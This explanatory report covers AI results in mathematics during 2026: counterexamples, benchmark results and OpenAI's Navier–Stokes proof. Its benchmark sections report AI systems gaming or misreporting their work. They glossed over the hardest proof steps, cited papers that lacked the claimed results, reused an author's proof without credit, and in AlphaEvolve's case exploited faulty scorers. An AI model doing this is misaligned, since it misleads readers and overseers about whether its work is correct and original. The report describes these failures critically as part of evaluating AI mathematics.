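Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. An expert might then think of replacing the Gaussian integers in Erdős's grid with another number system. Sawin proposed a further hint, to let the degree of the fields increase while using only primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. He thinks it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of *different* distances among n points, which used several surprising ideas. On this view, people may still be able to find proofs whose lists of hints are too long for AI, which would be a difference of degree. Gowers expects any remaining gap to be "quantitative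 rather than qualitative", and doubts that it will last.

A later experiment fits his guess that the hints are few. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on the problem without internet access, using a different model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the agents arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. But the developers already knew the conjecture was false, so this is a weaker test than the original discovery.

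### What other people did with the idea

Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved another conjecture associated with Erdős in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. It concerns how many different sums and products can be made from two members of a set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture was that for a large set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to n². Bloom and colleagues built sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most n^(2−c), where c is a positive constant. The conjecture may still hold for whole numbers.

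They say that the OpenAI counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree. They tried out ideas on GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma, but people produced the main ideas and wrote the paper. The proof needed much less number theory than the unit distance result. Solymosi (2026) then combined the two constructions in *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* to make sets with many unit distances as well as few sums and products.

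*Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) also applies the method in computer science, to a problem about how much information two parties must exchange. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (Cairo, Fenves and colleagues, November 2026) uses it to disprove a conjecture about waves. The conjecture says, roughly, that certain waves can concentrate strongly on a region only if some straight line meets a lot of it. The proof starts from a counterexample with a modest gain and combines many copies of it, which makes the gain exponential but requires many dimensions. It then uses number fields to bring the result back to the original dimension while preserving its algebraic relations.

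Some of the credit belongs to earlier number theorists. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026) calls a theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about towers of number fields "the star of the show", and describes it as the main driving force behind the unit distance construction too. That theorem was available before May 2026. The model's contribution was to show that fields of growing degree can turn a small gain into a fixed power in a problem of plane geometry. Mathematicians have since used this on problems the model was never given, which is good evidence that it found a reusable idea as well as a counterexample.

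Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught people something new about the problem. The proof showed how much number theory has to offer discrete geometry, but it did not provide the new geometric tools he would have expected from a proof of the conjecture.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A second famous counterexample, to the Jacobian conjecture, appeared in July 2026 with almost no record of how the AI system had found it. The conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which send each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it magnifies volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never merges points that are very close together. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, says that such a map never merges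 any two points, and that another polynomial map undoes it.

On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that violates this. In Tao's notation, with x, y and z for the variables, the three new coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture remains open for maps in two variables.

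Ramos and colleagues note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Forum users complained that the two mathematicians had not shared the conversation. One of them, j2kun, passed on a suggestion that Fable had started from an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, but that suggestion came from a chat with Claude. Another forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, links to a later run in which Fable succeeded. Its author recommends hints such as looking for a map that sends three points to one. Anyone who already knows the answer can give such hints, so the later run is little evidence of how the map was first found.

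### Tao's digestion

Judged by its formula alone, the counterexample seems to depend on an enormous coincidence. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18, and 1,329 coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. The map's three coordinates have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Others had already explained it geometrically, and he aimed to retell their explanation with as little advanced theory and as few "miracles" as possible.

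His version starts with the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- t − 1 times t² − 5t + 6
- t − 2 times t² − 4t + 3
- t − 3 times t² − 3t + 2

Multiplication is thus a polynomial map that sends three different pairs to the same product. But pairs that are close together have different products, as long as the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's roots. This is because a small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Under the Jacobian conjecture, this combination is impossible.

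The set of pairs must also have the same dimension as the set of products. A linear polynomial has two coefficients and a quadratic has three, so a pair has five. One equation keeps the roots apart and also rules out doubling one factor and halving the other. A second equation fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The pairs and their products then each form a three-dimensional set.

The conjecture, however, is about ordinary three-dimensional space, and a set defined by two equations is usually more complicated. Tao writes the linear polynomial's coefficients as a and b, and the quadratic's as c, d and e. The equations are then a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1. If a is not zero, they determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b = c = 1, while d and e are free. The two parts fit together smoothly, and three free coordinates describe the whole set.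 Rewriting the multiplication in these coordinates gives the original formula, up to minor changes.

There are three essentially different ways to choose the second equation, and only one of them works. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". He has reduced more than a thousand apparent coincidences to one. Li and Cohn faced a similar mystery with their kissing arrangements, so the remaining coincidence does not show that the result is foreign to human mathematics.

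The explanation may not be entirely human either. Weinreich (2026), who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that Tao's digestion is "itself a report of AI-generated thoughts". Tao says only that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several calculations. He also acknowledges help from AI tools in a separate piece, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, which tries to use as little algebraic number theory as possible. Even if AI supplied part of the explanation, readers who follow it can see why the map merges three points.

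### Two categories of AI result

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argued in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's mathematical advances generally fall into two categories: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, and new uses of known techniques, such as the unit distance result. Schneier and Rafi say that none of these advances required an extensive new theory.

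The categories overlap. The unit distance result is both a counterexample and a new use of known techniques, and the Jacobian result may be too. Schneier and Rafi think that Fable combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. But if Fable began with polynomial multiplication, it also put familiar algebra to a new use, and only the unpublished conversation could show whether it did.

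Proofs of general statements fit only the second category. The new sphere packing bound, for example, takes the known Cohn–Elkies method to its limit. In an August post quoted in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers says that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well". When he first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had not. He found it easier to imagine a machine reaching a counterexample by luck than reaching a proof that needed a major new idea.

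Many human breakthroughs would fall into the same two categories. Viazovska, for example, applied modular forms to the existing Cohn–Elkies method. The human disproof of the sum-product conjecture belongs in both categories. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, compares it to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both are short, clever arguments that settled well-known problems. Litt thinks such cases have been rare and that famous problems usually require new theory.

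People have built such theories, and the unit distance proof depends on several of them. If AI systems could only ever recombine existing theory, that would be a strong argument for a difference in kind. But theories such as the one behind the towers of fields took many people decades to develop, and most mathematicians never create anything comparable, so it is too early to infer a permanent limit from the first year or so of AI results. Schneier and Rafi themselves expect AI to overcome this limitation "sooner rather than later", and OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, may already be an exception.

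## What tests of proof and tests of discovery measure

Most of the results described so far became known because somebody chose to announce them. They show that AI systems can find new constructions and proofs, but not how often the systems succeed. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems that every system attempts under the same rules, can measure this.

Competition problems used to be the standard test. OpenAI says one of its models scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. Harder tests have since replaced competition problems. They require a final answer, a written proof, a formal proof, or a solution to an unsolved problem.

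### Final answers

FrontierMath, an AI benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, they range from advanced undergraduate level to current research, and most have a final answer that can be checked objectively. Most of the problems are private, which helps keep them out of training data.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would solve fewer than half the problems even with unlimited attempts, in posts reproduced by lightnews.app (2025). Less than a year later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newer model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The estimated ceiling was therefore specific to GPT-5.

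A correct final answer gives little information about the reasoning behind it. Suppose the question is the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. Someone who tries three small cases and guesses the pattern will answer 1,000,000, and so will someone who can prove that the pattern holds. FrontierMath problems are much harder to guess, but a high score on them still shows only that a system can usually reach the right result, not how it does so.

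### First Proof's first two batches

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests whether AI systems can write complete proofs. Each batch has ten problems from the contributors' own research. The contributors have solved them but not published the solutions.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers posted the problems online and gave companies and the public a week to work on them. AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some answers were nearly impossible to check. It was also sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI said that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

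*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules. The organisers ran all the tests themselves, and each system had one attempt and 24 hours, with no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part directly, and three academic teams entered *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times and combine or check their work.

Thirty experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. They rated each one as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if it was badly written. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading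 by mathematicians.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade. Two more had at least one attempt that might be repairable with substantial work, and no system made real progress on the last. The best single system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Tao puts the computing costs at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

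The score of seven out of ten depends on how the problems were chosen, so it doesn't estimate how often AI can solve research problems in general. Before the test, contributors screened out easy problems by trying their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each. The models solved none of the final ten during this screening. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, while a mathematician starting on an open question cannot know whether a short proof exists.

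Referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In some proofs, the systems wrote that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. This makes errors hard to detect, because they are often in the parts that take the most expertise to check.

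### What the systems solved

One of the problems was a variation on the question of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band (a loop with a half twist). Richard Schwartz had worked on the original question on and off for about four years before publishing the answer, √3. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with triangles that could stretch and shrink in certain ways, so that the systems could not simply quote his theorem.

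Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Several solutions reused his phrasing, his terminology and even the letters in his diagrams without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism. But the systems still had to identify the old argument as relevant and make it work in a new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

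Another problem was whether the long-term statistical behaviour of an equation for heat in a rod with random disturbances could settle into more than one pattern. Three experts had needed four to five weeks to prove that it could not. One system found a correct proof by a different approach, which impressed the referees. The systems also produced new arguments for two other problems.

The problem that no system solved came from Larry Guth, who estimated that it had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time. The time people needed was therefore a poor guide to what the machines could do. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggested that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, not necessarily harder. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on Nature's coverage, also quotes Johannes Schmitt, whose team entered one of the harnesses.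 He said that the systems sometimes missed a clever key idea and sometimes had the right approach but failed to complete the details.

### The third batch

Frontier systems did better in October 2026 on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness, solved nine, and another harness, MerLean, solved four. Anthropic's Siege solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

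ProofCouncil and MerLean both used Astra, along with other models, so much of the difference between their scores of nine and four must come from how the harnesses used those models. First Proof scores measure the whole system. Astra's run cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's $1,888. In the previous batch, OpenAI's model cost $117 and ProofCouncil $3,200.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the referees now scored correctness, exposition and citations separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, a substantial improvement on earlier models, while seven of ProofCouncil's did. Exposition remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for it.

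A pass in First Proof is better evidence of understanding than a correct final answer, because expert referees have read the argument. But they could not ask follow-up questions, such as what happens when an assumption changes.

### Formal proofs

Formal proofs need no referee to check their logic, so they are much easier to grade. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) asks AI to prove properties of real computer systems in a formal language called TLA+. One such system is a protocol that keeps different processors' copies of the same data consistent. Of the 70 targets, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31, or 44.3%, and GPT-6 Astra proved 42.9%.

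As with Lean, people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a pass also does not show that the result is a new contribution to mathematics.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because a system may find a proof but be unable to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but a later formalisation took 1.2 million lines of code. The original proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the formal version had to prove that theorem from first principles.

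### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their importance and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. It has no internet access but can use an offline collection of mathematics papers.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models that Epoch AI tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gives a second estimate, based on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Evaluators judge the solutions without a known answer to compare them with. Astra's average score was 14%, and no other system reached 8%.

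Epoch AI also has a collection of open problems for which a program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution. One was to find a *Hadamard matrix* with 668 rows, which is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix. To check a table with 668 rows, a verifier has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer very little time.

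Verifying a solution does not show who had the idea. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited the solution to a team of three people and Claude. A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited people alone with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, even though they had worked with AI. One of those solvers had said that the boundaries between human and AI reasoning "are not clear". Epoch AI later introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases, according to its *FrontierMath* page.

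The need for a verifier also limits which problems a benchmark can include. Epoch AI dropped two problems because their verifiers could not reliably identify correct solutions, and another because the smallest counterexample might be too large to check. Problems whose solution would be a new theory are even less suitable.

The scores of a single model vary enormously across these tests:

| Test | What the system must produce | GPT-6 Astra's score |
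|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Final answers | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | Written proofs | 7 of 10 |
| *TLAPS-Bench* | Formal proofs about computer systems | 42.9% |
| *OpenProblemBench* | Solutions to open problems | 14% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Formal solutions to open problems | 3% |

The tests in the table differ in difficulty as well as in format, so they don't form a scale from calculation to understanding. The last two contain only problems that experts have failed to solve, and most mathematicians would score zero on FrontierMath Erdős.

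### Thirty tries and a checker

An unreliable method can achieve more when its results are easy to check. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent try. The chance that 30 tries all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so at least one succeeds about 96% of the time. With a proof checker, the user can run all 30 and keep any proof that passes.

Without a checker, the user has 30 proofs, about three of them correct, and no way to tell which. Picking one at random gives a 10% chance of success, the same as a single try. An expert could read all 30, but that might take weeks.

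Even a checker that rejects most wrong proofs can accept almost as many wrong proofs as correct ones. Suppose three of 30 attempted proofs are correct, and the checker accepts every correct proof and one in ten wrong ones. It will accept three correct proofs and, on average, 2.7 wrong ones. A search can make this worse by exploiting the checker's flaws, as AlphaEvolve's programs did with faulty scorers.

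In further experiments, Epoch AI ran Astra repeatedly on the Erdős problems with larger budgets and varying setups, and the number of solved problems rose from two to five. Astra solved two of the five every time, one in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three attempts. A single attempt at each problem could easily have missed the last three.

But Astra also made 172 attempts on the remaining problems and solved none. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been about 97%. Astra's chance per attempt was probably very small on most of these problems, so a few more tries would be unlikely to help.

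A success after many tries is also weaker evidence of understanding than a success on the first, because the checker may have identified the right answer. Mathematicians make many failed attempts too, but they usually have to recognise for themselves which one works.

### Contamination and missing failures

A system can also pass a test because the answer was in its training data or it found the answer online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

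Finding a forgotten paper is useful but is not discovery, and many other cases are less clear. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to combining known techniques in a way that counts as legitimate research. The Möbius band solutions fall between the two. First Proof uses unpublished problems, which rules out copying the exact solution but not adapting a similar one.

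Public benchmarks also become contaminated over time. Solutions to the Erdős problems will eventually enter training data, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

Unreported failures, which Tao complained about, make success look more common than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In Epoch AI's experiments, each successful attempt on the five Erdős problems cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each problem solved.

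Some developers do report how many problems they tried. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of about 4,000 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Practice varies even among testers. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its open-problem pages in June 2026, although it published the failures on the Erdős problems.

### Questions, definitions and theories

In all these tests, a person has chosen the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can do this. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future research. Tao analyzes only problem solving and says theory building needs a separate analysis.

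The value of a question or definition is hard to test because it depends on what people later do with it. For example, the theory behind towers of number fields was about 60 years old when the unit distance proof used it, so no referee in the 1960s could have credited it for that use.

Experts can still make useful predictions. Epoch AI asks mathematicians to rate the significance of its open problems in advance. Will Brian, who contributed one of them, expected a solution to be publishable and fairly likely to raise new questions. After AI solved it, he planned to write up the result, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Referees could likewise rate questions without knowing whether a person or a machine posed them, then compare their ratings with what happened later.

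Some current benchmarks already test the choice of concepts on a small scale. Proving that a computer system never reaches a bad state usually requires an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds 2, and the task is to prove that it never shows 7. "The counter does not show 7" is no use as an invariant, because a counter showing 5 satisfies it and the next step gives 7. "The counter shows an even number" works. The task does not mention even numbers, so the prover has to introduce the concept.

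In *TLAPS-Bench*, Astra sometimes simplified a proof by finding a good invariant, while Sol was more persistent at developing a proof step by step. Their scores were nearly the same, but Astra used about half as many tokens, partly because it stopped sooner when it was stuck. *OpenProblemBench* describes cases where representing a problem differently led to a general proof. Finding an invariant and changing a representation both involve choosing a useful concept for a given problem, which is still far from building a theory that makes many problems easier.

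### Noticing what is false

Someone who understands a subject should also notice when a statement is false. FrontierMath Erdős tests part of this ability, because the system must determine whether a conjecture is true. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs. First Proof's second batch also included questions that left the answer open, such as the one about heat in a rod.

A false statement is harder to notice when the request presents it as true. A test could mix false "theorems" with true ones, ask for a proof of each, and give credit on the false ones only to systems that object. Slightly altered versions of true theorems would work best, since a system that relied on resemblance to known results would probably miss the changes.

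Recognising one's own false proofs is a related ability, which First Proof began to reward in October. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a system that gave no answer scored zero, so a wrong answer could score worse than none. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege withheld answers to five of the ten problems, but two of the five answers it submitted failed. Ten problems are too few to show how well Siege could judge its own work, but larger tests of this kind could.

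### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

AI systems do best where success is easy to check. Their proofs can be correct but badly explained, and their high benchmark scores do not carry over fully to other work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that led Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

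One interpretation is that the systems have learned to produce what a checker accepts but don't understand it. Tao writes that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. The proofs that skimmed over their hardest steps fit this description, because they looked like proofs but lacked the part that required an idea.

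Alternatively, the gap may reflect training: systems may be better at proving than explaining because they have practised it more. A proof checker can give a clear signal millions of times, while judgements about whether an explanation is helpful or a question is worth asking are slow, expensive and often disputed. Tao calls exposition a "fuzzier" target than verification and expects AI to improve at it considerably.

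First Proof's results partly support this. Citations improved substantially between June and October, and ProofCouncil's were better than those of Astra alone, although Astra was one of its main models. If AI systems were inherently unable to relate a proof to earlier work, their citations would not have improved so quickly. Human work can also separate proof from explanation, as Thurston's papers on foliations show.

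The training explanation is less well supported for posing questions and building theories, because there are no comparable scores showing whether systems are improving. Better training signals might also produce writing that pleases graders without helping readers. More evidence should come soon, at least for exposition, because First Proof plans its next batch for the first half of January 2027.

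## OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a team of AI agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Scientific American, only one of the seven had been solved before. Four weeks later, OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, and hardly anyone understood any of them.

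### Which Navier–Stokes problem the proof settles

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The main one, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* gives it, is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, and the first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The third term is internal friction, and the viscosity ν sets its strength. The fourth comes from differences in the pressure p, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation makes the fluid incompressible. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid if a singularity formed.

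The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Statements A and B say that without an outside force, a smooth flow stays smooth forever. Statements C and D say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. (A and C concern infinite space, B and D a space that repeats like wallpaper.)

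OpenAI proved C and D. C and D allow a force and A and B do not, so all four statements could still be true. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) describes the unforced alternatives as untouched. The proofs answer the prize problem, but nobody knows whether a viscous fluid with no force on it can blow up.

The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while the force f stays smooth. Any flow satisfies the equation if f is defined as the left side, but when the flow blows up, that f normally does too. For f to stay smooth, the separate terms on the left side must become infinite in a way that leaves their sum smooth.

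### A shrinking vortex

OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that starts from rest. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and flows out along it, both up and down. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in their arms, and the outflow makes room for more fluid to move in.

Let τ be the time left before the singularity. The radius of the column's core is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2 − h), and the speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. When τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the radius falls to a tenth, the height falls to slightly more than a tenth, and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's volume therefore falls to about a thousandth, while the square of the speed rises about a hundredfold. Its kinetic energy falls to about a tenth, which is how the speed can become infinite while the energy stays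 finite.

The core has to join a calmer outer flow, and in the ring between them the terms of the equations do not cancel. An outside force would have to be infinite to supply the missing push. The construction instead adds small pulses to the ring so that the fluid's own motion supplies it. Fluid that a pulse moves outwards circles slightly faster than average, and fluid that it moves inwards circles slightly slower. Both movements therefore carry spin outwards, even though the pulse's velocities average to zero around the ring.

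An exponentially small outside force starts each pulse. The pulse grows by drawing energy from the vortex, and viscosity later damps it. The ring lacks momentum both around the axis and along it, so the construction needs two families of pulses, combined in the right proportions. Pulses on ever finer scales, together with further corrections, keep the remaining force smooth right up to the singularity.

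### How the agents found it

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved and decided to try the model on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

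Staff also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of them, proving that a fluid with no viscosity can develop a singularity without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours formalising the proof in Lean.

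People therefore chose the problem, divided up the search and decided where to concentrate the computing power. OpenAI does not report that these people contributed a mathematical idea, and it says that the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. The agents received more guidance than the model behind the unit distance proof did, but much less than AlphaEvolve's users often gave.

A complete record of the search would be hard to use. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading them all nonstop would take more than 700 years, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

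### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result he had proved with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic employee who announced the Jacobian counterexample. The two had spent a year on problems closely related to OpenAI's, with help from several companies' models, and had proved that a fluid without viscosity can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first, and that the rumour that prompted its own project was about them.

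Part of the dispute was about data. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products for their unpublished work, and Quanta Magazine read Buckmaster's statement as suggesting that OpenAI's staff or agents may have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, or that anyone looked up user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the two proofs differ significantly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

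The other part was about where the ideas came from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building singular flows by hand. They add up an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. By 2023 they had obtained a singularity in a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was too rough for the prize problem. Both AI-assisted teams got past this obstacle and, according to Quanta Magazine, relied heavily on the pair's work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

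The section on previous work in OpenAI's manuscript does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. It does credit earlier researchers with using oscillations to produce a desired push in a fluid, as the pulses do. Without the agents' messages, outsiders cannot tell how much the proof draws on the two men's papers, which the agents may have read in their copy of the internet. Even if it draws on them heavily, the agents' contribution includes the step from a rough force to a smooth one in a viscous fluid, which the two men had not managed. Martínez-Zoroa said it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

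The rumour may also have helped, even if it contained no mathematics, by suggesting that current methods could solve problems of this difficulty. Mathematicians who had worked on Navier–Stokes for decades had no such encouragement. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### 372 problems out of 4,000

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company asked an independent group of mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, how to share the results. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

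These proofs needed far less computation than the Navier–Stokes one. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to an OpenAI press release quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, which counted 377 problems. The exceptions were work on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, Quanta Magazine reports. It wrote all the papers, and a person edited only one.

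The model solved 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%. Counting the 722 manuscripts instead would nearly double the rate, but many problems have more than one manuscript. Solving about one in eleven open research problems is remarkable, though the model failed on more than 3,600.

However, OpenAI describes the 372 as problems that the model solved or made progress on, and these are different achievements. Some of the results described in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) settle a question completely. One is a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Others improve a bound but leave the main question open. For example, the release contains a method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. Nobody has proved that this is the best possible, and the exponent might go as low as 2. If only half of the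 372 were complete solutions, the rate of complete solutions would be less than 5%.

Even a complete solution can be a small advance. Since the 1960s, the fastest known methods for a standard calculation, the Fourier transform of n numbers, had taken about n log n steps. The new method replaces log n with roughly (log n)^0.9999999999999. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one part in a trillion for any input that a computer could store. The result still breaks a famous barrier, but a count of solved problems gives it the same weight as a result that changes a whole field.

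According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI said it had used Lean to formally verify about half of the results and had found no errors by the model in these proofs, though formalisation had exposed a handful of mistakes in the existing literature.

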